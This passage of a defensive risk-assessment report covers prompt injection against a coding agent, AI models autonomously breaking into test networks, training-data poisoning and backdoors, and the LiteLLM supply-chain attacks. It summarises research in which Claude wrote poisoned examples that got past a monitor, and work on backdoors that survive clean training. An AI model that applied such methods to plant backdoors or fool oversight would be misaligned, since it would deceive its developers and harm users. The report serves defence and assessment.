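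The buyer can ask for test results and for notice of major changes. ETSI's standard supports such requests by requiring developers to tell system operators about threats the developers cannot resolve. But in the second rating, the most credit should go to controls the buyer can apply and check itself. It can give VibeCoder a folder of harmless sample data instead of access to the whole file store, and it can have its own programmers review the code before publication. It may not be able to stop the agent from opening a malicious link, because the request would leave from the vendor's network without passing through the buyer's firewall.

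If the assessor cannot find out whether a control exists, they should rate the scenario as though it doesn't. This will sometimes be unfair to a careful vendor, but it gives the vendor a reason to produce evidence.

### How the ratings change with the use

CSA's other two examples are automated systems for client onboarding (checking and registering new customers) and fraud detection. An assessor could consider indirect prompt injection in all three examples.

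VibeCoder encounters a hostile web page only if its search leads to one, whereas an onboarding agent reads documents that strangers send it directly. An attacker can send the agent an instruction at any time and try again under another name, so the likelihood rating should be higher. The impact is also different in kind, because a successful attacker might get an account in a false name or see another applicant's passport. An error may also exclude an honest applicant, a harm that would not be counted in a rating based only on the company's losses.

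In fraud detection, the people whose behaviour the system examines include criminals who benefit from deceiving it. Injection might rate lower than in onboarding, because a transaction record consists mostly of amounts, dates and account numbers, and a hidden instruction would need a free-text field such as a payment reference. Evasion might rate higher, since a fraudster can change the size and timing of payments without submitting any text.

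The impact in fraud detection depends heavily on what the system is allowed to do. If it only flags payments for an investigator, a mistake wastes some of the investigator's time or lets a fraud through. If it also freezes accounts, an attacker could use it to cut honest customers off from their money. The impact rating could rise from 2 to 4 even if the model and the input are identical. Assessors therefore can't simply reuse an assessment when the same software is put to a different use.

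### The case against multiplying ratings

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) argued that risk matrices, the tables that combine likelihood and impact ratings, have mathematical faults that filling them in carefully cannot fully fix. He objected that they distinguish poorly between risks, produce errors, lead to bad allocation of money and rely on subjective ratings.

To see the problem of resolution, suppose a company defines its scales as follows. A likelihood of 2 means a 1–5% chance in a year, 3 means 5–20%, and 4 means 20–50%. An impact of 4 means a loss between €100,000 and €1 million. Now compare two threats:

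- Threat A has a 6% chance of costing €110,000. It scores 4 × 3 = 12, and its expected loss is €6,600 a year.
- Threat B has a 4% chance of costing €900,000. It scores 4 × 2 = 8, and its expected loss is €36,000 a year.

The company would deal with A first, although B is more than five times as large. Cox calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than a tenth.

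CSA gave the injected link these same two scores before and after controls. On this company's scales, a fall from 12 to 8 could mean that the chance of a leak went from 5.1% to 4.9%, or from 19% to 1.5%. The true reduction in risk could therefore be anywhere from 4% to more than 90%, even though the score fell by a third. This mismatch comes from multiplying ordinal ratings, which show the order of the steps but not the distance between them, so a likelihood of 4 need not be twice a likelihood of 2.

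Matrices do worst when frequent threats tend to be mild and severe threats tend to be rare. Suppose a matrix scores likelihood and impact from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as high. A threat with likelihood 0.4 and impact 0.35 is low on both, so it gets a low rating. A threat with likelihood 0.6 and impact 0.15 is high on one, so it gets a middle rating. But multiplying likelihood by impact gives 0.14 for the first threat and 0.09 for the second, so the matrix ranks them in the wrong order. If likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75, as they do here, every threat with a middle rating has a smaller product than every threat with a low rating. Cox described matrices in such cases as "worse than useless", because tossing a coin would give better decisions. Many cybersecurity threats fit this pattern, from daily junk requests to the once-in-a-decade theft of a database.

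Cox also worked out rules that a matrix must follow for its colours to agree with the underlying quantities. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the theorem for project managers. One rule is that a red cell (high risk) must not share an edge with a green cell (low risk), because near that edge some of the red risks will be smaller than some of the green ones. Another is that the lowest likelihood column cannot contain a red cell if the column extends down to zero, because that cell would include threats with almost no chance of happening. Many managers would dislike the second rule because they want a catastrophe to be red however improbable it is. That may be a reasonable policy, but a matrix that follows it no longer ranks threats by expected loss.

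### The defenders' reply

Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but he defends them as useful in a workshop. He says they promote discussion, which is sometimes more valuable than the rating itself, bring some consistency, and keep attention on the highest priorities. He also argues that critics do not show how a matrix performs in practice when they test a badly defined one separately from the information that people put into it.

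This argument has some merit. If a programmer rates the injected link at 2 and a lawyer rates it at 4, they will have to explain their ratings, and one of them may know that the shared folder contains customer contracts. That conversation is useful even if nobody multiplies the ratings. Better definitions also help with the subjectivity that Cox complained about.

But better definitions don't fix the problem with comparing threats A and B, because those scales were already precise and the ratings were correct. The defence is more convincing when a company uses the matrix to start a discussion than when it uses it to decide how to spend a budget. A company could reasonably use the ratings to discard the obviously minor threats, and then estimate the rest in money.

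### Estimating frequency and loss

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for a fully quantitative assessment that uses ranges of values, ratio scales and probability distributions. On a ratio scale, such as money or events per year, 4 is twice as much as 2, so multiplication makes sense.

Here is how the company might do this for the injected link. The figures are invented, and the company is 90% confident that each quantity's true value is between the low and high values.

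| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile pages the agent reads in a year | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Share of those pages that get confidential data out | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Loss from each leak | €40,000 | €200,000 | €1 million |

With the middle values, the company expects 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 leaks a year, or one every six or seven years. The expected loss is 0.15 × €200,000 = €30,000 a year. If leaks occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14%. On the scales above, this risk has a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 4, so its matrix score would be 12.

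Suppose that a control stops 80% of the leaks and costs €15,000 a year. The expected loss falls by €24,000 to €6,000, so the control is worth buying. The yearly chance of a leak falls to about 3%, and the matrix score falls to 8. That score is correct, but the company couldn't have used it to decide whether to spend the €15,000. With these figures, the control pays for itself if it stops more than half of the leaks, so a test needs to establish only whether it does, not whether the true figure is 75% or 85%.

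The uncertainty is large, and the company shouldn't hide it behind the middle values. The first quantity could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way and the others by a factor of 5. It is unlikely that all three are at their extremes together. If the errors are independent and each quantity follows a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve that suits quantities uncertain by a multiple), the combined factor is

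exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 5)²)) ≈ 12.5.

The company can then be 90% confident that the expected loss is between about €2,400 and €376,000 a year. The average is about €98,000, more than three times the middle estimate of €30,000, because the rare bad combinations are so expensive. A company that looked only at the middle estimate would spend too little on protection.

These numbers are guesses, but a likelihood score of 3 is also a guess about the same things. The longer calculation lets a colleague dispute one number at a time and replace it when better evidence arrives. However, it takes more work, and expressing a guess in euros can make it look more reliable than it is. It also measures some harms poorly. If a leak exposes an employee's medical history, for example, the fine and legal fees don't reflect what the employee has lost.

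### Why likelihood ratings age

A likelihood rating includes a guess about how many people will attempt an attack, which depends on what an attempt costs them. Suppose an intruder has a 1 in 20 chance of extorting €10,000 from a small company, so an attempt is worth €500 on average. The company is safe if an attempt takes a week of a skilled person's time, because that time is worth more than €500, but it becomes a target if the cost falls to €150 of computing, even though nothing about the company has changed.

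Evidence from late 2026 suggests that costs are moving in this direction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company network and has no deliberately planted way in. Its design had been through threat modelling and a security review, so it represents a company that has done much of what an assessor would ask.

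OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test range in all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

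An assessor can't use the 100% success rate as a likelihood estimate, because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. Criminals who use the public version would face the safeguards, and many real companies have someone watching for intruders. The result is better evidence about cost than about the chance of a breach at a particular company.

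It also shows how quickly a judgement can go out of date. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an earlier AISI range, a 32-step attack called The Last Ones, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes a related measure, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded the projections. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9, so an annual review planned around the first estimate would allow for less than half the change implied by the second.

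Criminals may not need the best models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's finding that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. These prices are per run and don't account for how often a run succeeds. On The Last Ones, open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones. AISI cautions that this research doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. Still, a company that expects to use VibeCoder for two years should consider which models attackers may be able to download in the second year.

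Attackers are already using such tools outside the laboratory. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing what they want.

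Cheaper automated attacks affect some of VibeCoder's ratings more than others. The flawed web application is the most exposed, because it is on the public internet and an automated attacker can examine it for a few euros. Assuming that nobody will bother to look is now a poor reason to rate its likelihood as low, though it may have been a good enough reason a year ago. The rating for accidentally overwriting files hardly changes, because no attacker is involved. The injected link is in between, because cheaper models let attackers produce many more hostile pages but don't necessarily make VibeCoder more likely to follow the instructions in one.

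The money calculation can show the effect of such a change. Suppose the number of hostile pages that the agent reads rises from 3 to 30 a year, while the control still stops 80% of leaks. The company should then expect 0.3 leaks a year and a yearly loss of €60,000, twice what it expected before it bought the control. The yearly chance of a leak is about 26%, which raises the residual score from 8 to 16. The original rating is now wrong, even though the control works as well as it did on the day of the assessment. If the assessor records the assumed number of hostile pages and the date, the next person can notice when the rating is out of date.

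## Poisoned documents in the data pipeline

A hostile web page can affect VibeCoder only if the agent opens it while working. An attacker can also act much earlier, by publishing text that a developer later collects to train a model. The likelihood of such data poisoning depends partly on how much text the attacker must plant. Researchers used to express that amount as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safe, because even 0.1% of a large model's data is more text than most attackers could plant.

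In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model they trained. The percentage of training data that is poisoned was therefore the wrong measure of what an attack requires. The researchers worked mainly at Anthropic (which develops the Claude models), AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI.

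### The 250-document experiment

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half that amount and on double it. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each body of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

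The test used a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each token of a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough for the backdoor to work.

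The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many poisoned documents an attacker would need if success required 0.1% of the data, a share that earlier researchers had tested.

| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
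| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

In the experiment, poisoning the largest model took the attacker the same amount of work as poisoning the smallest. An assessor who judged difficulty by the percentage of training data that must be poisoned would mistakenly think the largest model 22 times harder to poison and give it a lower likelihood rating. The larger model may even be the easier target, because its developer has to collect text from more places and an attacker needs access to only some of them.

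Percentages also make spot checks look more useful than they are. If the clean documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's data contains about 260 million of them. A reviewer who reads 10,000 documents chosen at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. For the smallest model, the chance is about 19%.

### More harmful behaviour and later training

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so they did not measure how many an outsider would have to publish for 250 to survive collection and filtering. An attacker would need to get 2,500 into the collection if the developer's filter removed 90% of them, and 25,000 if it removed 99%. Long runs of random tokens should also be easy to filter out, but poison written for a purpose more useful to an attacker may not be.

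In pretraining, the only other behaviour the researchers tested was a switch from English to German. They did test harmful behaviour in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a pretrained model to a task or teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They left open whether complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking malicious actions in particular circumstances, needs more poisoned documents.

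The experiments also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that turns a raw model into a product. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned documents had been mixed into the training data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned to plant a backdoor. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, and the backdoor survived. In the most successful version of the attack, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The largest model's success rate for a single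 attempt could be as low as about 8%, but a deployed agent gets many requests. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability.

At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried a share of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in those documents. At that share, the largest model's attack success rate was still above zero, though they trained only one model per setting at these lower rates. A small amount of poison can therefore survive clean training, but nobody has shown that 250 documents reliably produce a dangerous agent.

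Other evidence is more reassuring. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The results may differ because the poison entered at a different stage or taught a different behaviour. An assessor can't assume that later training will remove a backdoor, and ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal one that remains. As with prompt injection, it is safer to limit what a compromised model could do, for example by running the agent on a machine with no confidential files or internet connection.

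### Who can write to the data

An assessment has to cover more than pretraining text. The May 2025 joint guidance on AI data security, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) with partners in the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, recommends that organisations protect data from planning through to daily operation. The table combines this advice with ordinary security practice for the stages that the guidance covers only briefly.

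| Stage | Who can put something in | Check | Evidence of origin to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web collection | Anyone who can publish a page, edit a public encyclopaedia or buy an expired web domain | Comparison with a recorded fingerprint; agreement among independent sites | Address, time of collection and fingerprint of the original file |
| Labelling | Employees, contractors and companies that sell labelled data | A second person labels a sample without seeing the first label | Who chose each label, when and under which instructions |
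| Fine-tuning | Contractors, employees and any model that writes examples | Review of the examples, then tests of the tuned model | The author, or the exact model and version that wrote the example |
| User feedback | Any user, including one person with many accounts | Limits per account; new tests before the feedback changes the model in use | Account, time, model version and the answer the user rated |
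| Retrieval at run time | Anyone who can add or edit a document in the collection the system searches | Restricted editing rights; approval of new versions | The version of each document that the model received for each answer |

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. A digital signature adds proof of who approved a version. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend signing the original data, having anyone who changes it sign the new version, and recording the history in a log where entries can be added but not altered. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

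A document can be poisoned before it is hashed or signed, and neither a hash nor a signature would reveal this. Provenance records are most useful when someone discovers a bad source. A developer with good records can find everything from that source and every model trained on it. Without them, the developer may have to guess which data to remove or throw away far more than necessary.

Companies that rent a model usually can't inspect any of this. The agencies suggest asking the supplier to certify that its training data contained no known compromised data. But a supplier that never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign that. Companies learn more by asking which sources the supplier used, how it filters them and how well the filter did in tests.

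### Web pages and public encyclopaedias

Some large image collections are lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the files. If a domain expires, an attacker can buy it and replace its images, and everyone who downloads the collection later gets the replacements. The agencies estimate that buying enough domains for an effective attack would cost roughly $1,000 for many collections and as little as $60 for some. A hash stops this attack if the collection's curator recorded it when first examining the image and developers discard any file that doesn't match.

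Wikipedia is exposed in another way because it publishes a copy of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, so that the copy includes the edit before a volunteer corrects it. Analysts have estimated that this method could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. According to Souly and colleagues, that would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models, or more than 1,600 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model. Wikipedia could copy its pages in random order, or freeze edits long enough for volunteers to review them. Both measures depend on reviewers noticing the change, and a subtle one may look reasonable.

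Pages gathered by a general web crawler are harder to protect because they have no curator and no trusted original to compare with. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest accepting an item only if many different websites carry it, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. This check works better for common facts than for specialist ones, since a correct statement about a rare disease may appear on only two or three sites. The agencies advise organisations that can't examine crawled data properly not to use it for now.

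### Labels, examples and feedback

Labelling is expensive, so many organisations buy labelled data or use public sets. Smith and Ingram point out that this exposes them to attacks through suppliers and insiders. Recent research suggests that an attacker can create a backdoor by changing labels alone, without adding any documents.

Suppose a contractor falsifies 50 labels in a set of 10,000. If a second person relabels 200 items at random, the sample has about a 63% chance of including at least one false label, and a single disagreement would look like an ordinary mistake. A record of who chose each label makes the check much stronger. If that contractor labelled only 500 items, 10% of their labels are false, which should stand out if other contractors disagree with the checker 2% of the time.

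Fine-tuning data increasingly comes from other models, and reading it may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In research that Anthropic published in July 2025, a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour, which goes against the developers' intentions, could spread in the same way through data that looked harmless. The effect occurred only when both models shared a base model, so a developer needs to know which model wrote each example to tell whether the risk applies. The developer should store this record separately from the training text, because a tag that appears on every example from one source could become a trigger.

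Users' ratings of answers are easy to manipulate because strangers can submit them through the product. The agencies want organisations to protect feedback as strictly as other training data and to test the model again whenever they add new feedback. The share of poisoned data seems to matter more here than in pretraining. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Rando and Tramèr that poisoning less than about 5% of such preference data did not create a universal backdoor, meaning one that works for any harmful request. In a set of 200,000 ratings, 5% is 10,000, which is a lot of work for an attacker. But if a small company has only 2,000 ratings, 5% is 100, and one person with ten accounts could submit those in an afternoon.

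### Documents retrieved at run time

An attacker who can change a retrieved document doesn't need 250 documents or a training run. If an employee of the online shop changes the refund period on the policy page from 30 days to 300, the assistant may approve late refunds from the next message onwards. A prompt injection filter would find nothing, because the page contains a false statement rather than an instruction to the model. Instructions hidden in documents are another danger, and Smith and Ingram mention a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, involving retrieved documents, that could have leaked data.

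The joint guidance gives no specific advice on retrieval, but its advice to log the path that data takes through a system applies here. The shop could let only the finance manager approve new versions of the policy, and set the retrieval program to reject any version without that approval. This poison is easier to remove than poison in a trained model, because the shop can restore the old page in a minute. It would then need its log of document versions to find the customers who received a wrong answer.

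### Why screening misses some poison

Most checks on training data involve looking for suspicious items and removing them. Souly and colleagues think this favours the defender, because attackers must choose their documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. The advantage is smaller if attackers can practise against the filter.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, had Claude produce training examples meant to get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, yet leave a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. They had deliberately made the test one-sided, and the monitor is only one of several defences, so the result doesn't show how often real poison would get through. But a filter that catches nearly all known poison may do much worse against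 someone who can keep testing new material on it. A developer that buys data should therefore count how often a supplier resubmits rejected batches, and shouldn't tell the supplier exactly why each one failed.

Filters can also improve. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method for predicting how training data will change a model's behaviour. The method found harmful examples in a real dataset that had already passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data.

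A better filter may still miss poison that works only in combination with other data. Clarke and colleagues demonstrated this in experiments summarised in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026). In a harmless test, a small model fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned examples never showed the planted behaviour, which was answering in German. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never without it. Their explanation is that training only on the poison leaves it unclear whether the behaviour belongs with the trigger or with the task in general, and that clean examples of the same task without the trigger resolve the ambiguity.

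The effect was smaller for misaligned behaviour. The share of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under one particular prompt, but stayed close to the untrained model's rate under an ordinary prompt. The researchers used small models and poisoned data they had made themselves, and they did not test pretraining. Even so, training a trial model on a suspicious batch alone now looks like an unreliable check, because a developer might see nothing wrong and approve the batch. The trial needs to use the same data mixture as the final model.

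These results also cast doubt on one recommendation in the joint guidance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples, for instance by making slight variations of existing examples. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, more than 20 times as much clean data gave the larger models no protection. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, clean data made the poison work, most strongly when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. Unrelated data did not have this effect in the German test, and training on clean data after the poisoning, rather than mixing the two, may still help. But an assessor shouldn't lower a likelihood rating merely because the developer added more clean data.

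Monitoring after launch has a similar weakness. The agencies treat a sudden change in performance as a sign of an attack and a gradual one as a sign that the world has changed since training. The rule is reasonable for crude poisoning, but it won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody has used yet.

### A general chatbot and a medical one

Poisoned training data can do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and Alyakin put false medical information into a popular training dataset. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where some of the researchers work. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the corrupted models performed as well as uncorrupted ones on the usual tests, so a buyer who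 relied on published scores would not notice the problem.

That percentage may not convert into a fixed number of documents like the 250, because the two kinds of poison may behave differently. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other document contradicts the poisoned ones, whereas a false claim about a common drug is contradicted by thousands of true ones. In the dataset that Alber and colleagues used, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, while the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. False claims about a rarely mentioned medicine might therefore need less poison, although that is a guess.

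Suppose a company uses the same poisoned model in a general chatbot and in one that advises hospital doctors. On a scale from 1 to 5, an assessor might rate the impact of a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish at 1 for the general chatbot, because the user can start again, and 2 for the medical one, because a doctor may lose time. A planted falsehood about a drug's dose might rate 3 for the general chatbot and 5 for the medical one. If the likelihood is also rated 3 for both products, multiplying impact by likelihood gives the falsehood a risk score of 9 in the general chatbot and 15 in the medical one.

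The likelihood may differ, however, because the medical product's developer can fine-tune it on carefully chosen literature, which could correct some errors. That literature also needs protection. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* found that fine-tuning on poisoned data could manipulate both open and commercial models in tasks covering prevention, diagnosis and treatment.

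The general chatbot can also do more harm than you would expect from its lower score, because so many people use it. Suppose it has 10 million conversations a month and the drug comes up in one of every 100,000, while the medical chatbot has 50,000 conversations and the drug comes up in one of every 500. Each will discuss the drug 100 times a month. If doctors act on 30% of those answers and members of the public on 10%, the medical chatbot causes 30 wrong decisions and the general one 10. This difference doesn't justify leaving medical misinformation out of the general chatbot's assessment. People will ask it for medical advice even if its provider states that it is not for that purpose, so this is a reasonably foreseeable misuse.

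Alber and colleagues also proposed a check that, according to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, could catch around nine-tenths of the harmful content. If it did equally well on answers about this drug, wrong decisions would fall from 30 a month to 3 in the hospitals and from 10 to 1 among the public. Three wrong doses a month in the hospitals would still be unacceptable. The medical chatbot could instead take every dose from an approved drug reference and show the doctor the passage. Poisoned training data would then matter much less for doses, and the drug reference would become one of the assets the hospital most needs to protect.

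## A compromised software package in an AI system

An attacker can also alter the software that an AI system depends on. None of the three threat-modelling methods found this risk in the e-mail reporting service. In 2026 attackers did this twice to LiteLLM, a free Python package that gives programs a single way to call more than 100 language-model services. Some developers build it into their own program as a library. Others run it as a gateway, a server that stores the keys to several model providers, forwards requests to them and tracks the cost.

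### How the attackers got in

Python developers usually install packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry. LiteLLM's team published new versions there through an automated pipeline that tested the code, scanned it for security flaws and uploaded it. Attackers had already compromised the scanner, a widely used program called Trivy.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame three weaknesses in the pipeline. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to one known version, so it could pick up the compromised one. All the steps ran in a shared environment. The keys for publishing to PyPI were permanent and stored where any step could read them. Trivy therefore had access to a key it did not need, and the attackers used that key to upload two versions of their own directly to PyPI. They did not change LiteLLM's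 public source code, so a developer who reviewed that code before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

The attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded the gateway part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts. The standard installer is a Python program, so installing this version was enough to run the malware, according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*.

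LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to servers, and environment variables, where developers often store keys to model providers. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a first-hand analysis, adds that on a cluster of machines run with Kubernetes, the malware also collected the whole cluster's secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every machine so the attackers could return.

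FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research agents, discovered the attack because an engineer's laptop froze. The engineer's code editor had started a tool server, a program that offers tools to a model. The server depended on LiteLLM and, according to FutureSearch's reconstruction of the session, fetched the new version six minutes after its upload. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until about 11,000 processes were running. Without that bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

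### How long it lasted and who was hit

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch says 46. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI runs the registry, so its figure is more believable. The shorter figures would also put the quarantine before the first report of the malware, which PyPI received 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. They would even put it before FutureSearch's discovery of the malware, which Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* places at 11:48, more than an hour after the first upload.

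The difference between a 40-minute window and a 152-minute window matters to a company trying to work out whether it was exposed. If its build system installed the newest LiteLLM ten times that day, at random times, the chance that at least one installation fell within a 40-minute window is 1 − (1 − 40/1440)¹⁰, or about 25%. For a 152-minute window, it is about 67%.

FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions in the 46 minutes it examined, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the longer period. One company's build system can download the same package hundreds of times, so neither figure is a count of victims. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installations took whatever version was latest. Many developers were exposed through other people's packages. Of the 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, 88% would have accepted a malicious version.

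The compromised package did not affect users of LiteLLM's hosted service or its official container image, which bundles the program with the other software it needs. The image used pinned versions and did not get LiteLLM from PyPI.

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, was the first organisation to confirm a breach publicly, according to SANS (2026), a security training organisation. Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. An extortion gang claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of its data, but Nolan (2026) reported that it was unclear how the gang had obtained it. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the LiteLLM attack affected over 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 build pipelines (SC Media, 2026). These figures come from CloudSEK's reconstruction of who was exposed, so they are not counts of confirmed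 breaches.

### The second compromise

After March, LiteLLM's team began running the pipeline's steps in separate environments and replacing the permanent publishing keys with short-lived ones. Attackers got in again in October by a different route. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this attack back to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published the master key for an experimental AI agent platform. The team removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it.

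On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and stole the token that the platform's agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where LiteLLM stores its code, so it gave the attacker control of every project in the account, although the agents needed only a small part of that access.

The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens, redirected the release pipeline to malicious code, and used one stolen identity to start a release and another to approve it. Approval normally required a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the team had relaxed that rule the same week to publish more often. Wang points out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

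The pipeline published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The copy on PyPI stayed up until 13:23 and the container images until 14:20. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that this version, like 1.82.8, stole credentials through code that ran when Python started. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports the security company Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads.

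Two controls that looked good in March failed in October. FutureSearch had argued that accepting uploads only from a project's official pipeline would have prevented the first attack. That is probably right, but in October the official pipeline published the malware. The official container images, safe in March, were also malicious in October. An assessor who had rated the likelihood as low because "we use the official image" would have had to revise that rating.

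### Why a small component can have a large impact

*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, explains that the gateway collects the providers' keys in one database, so a break-in on that server exposes all of them. Thieves can use the keys to run models at the victim's expense, which security researchers call "LLMjacking". In October, within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use.

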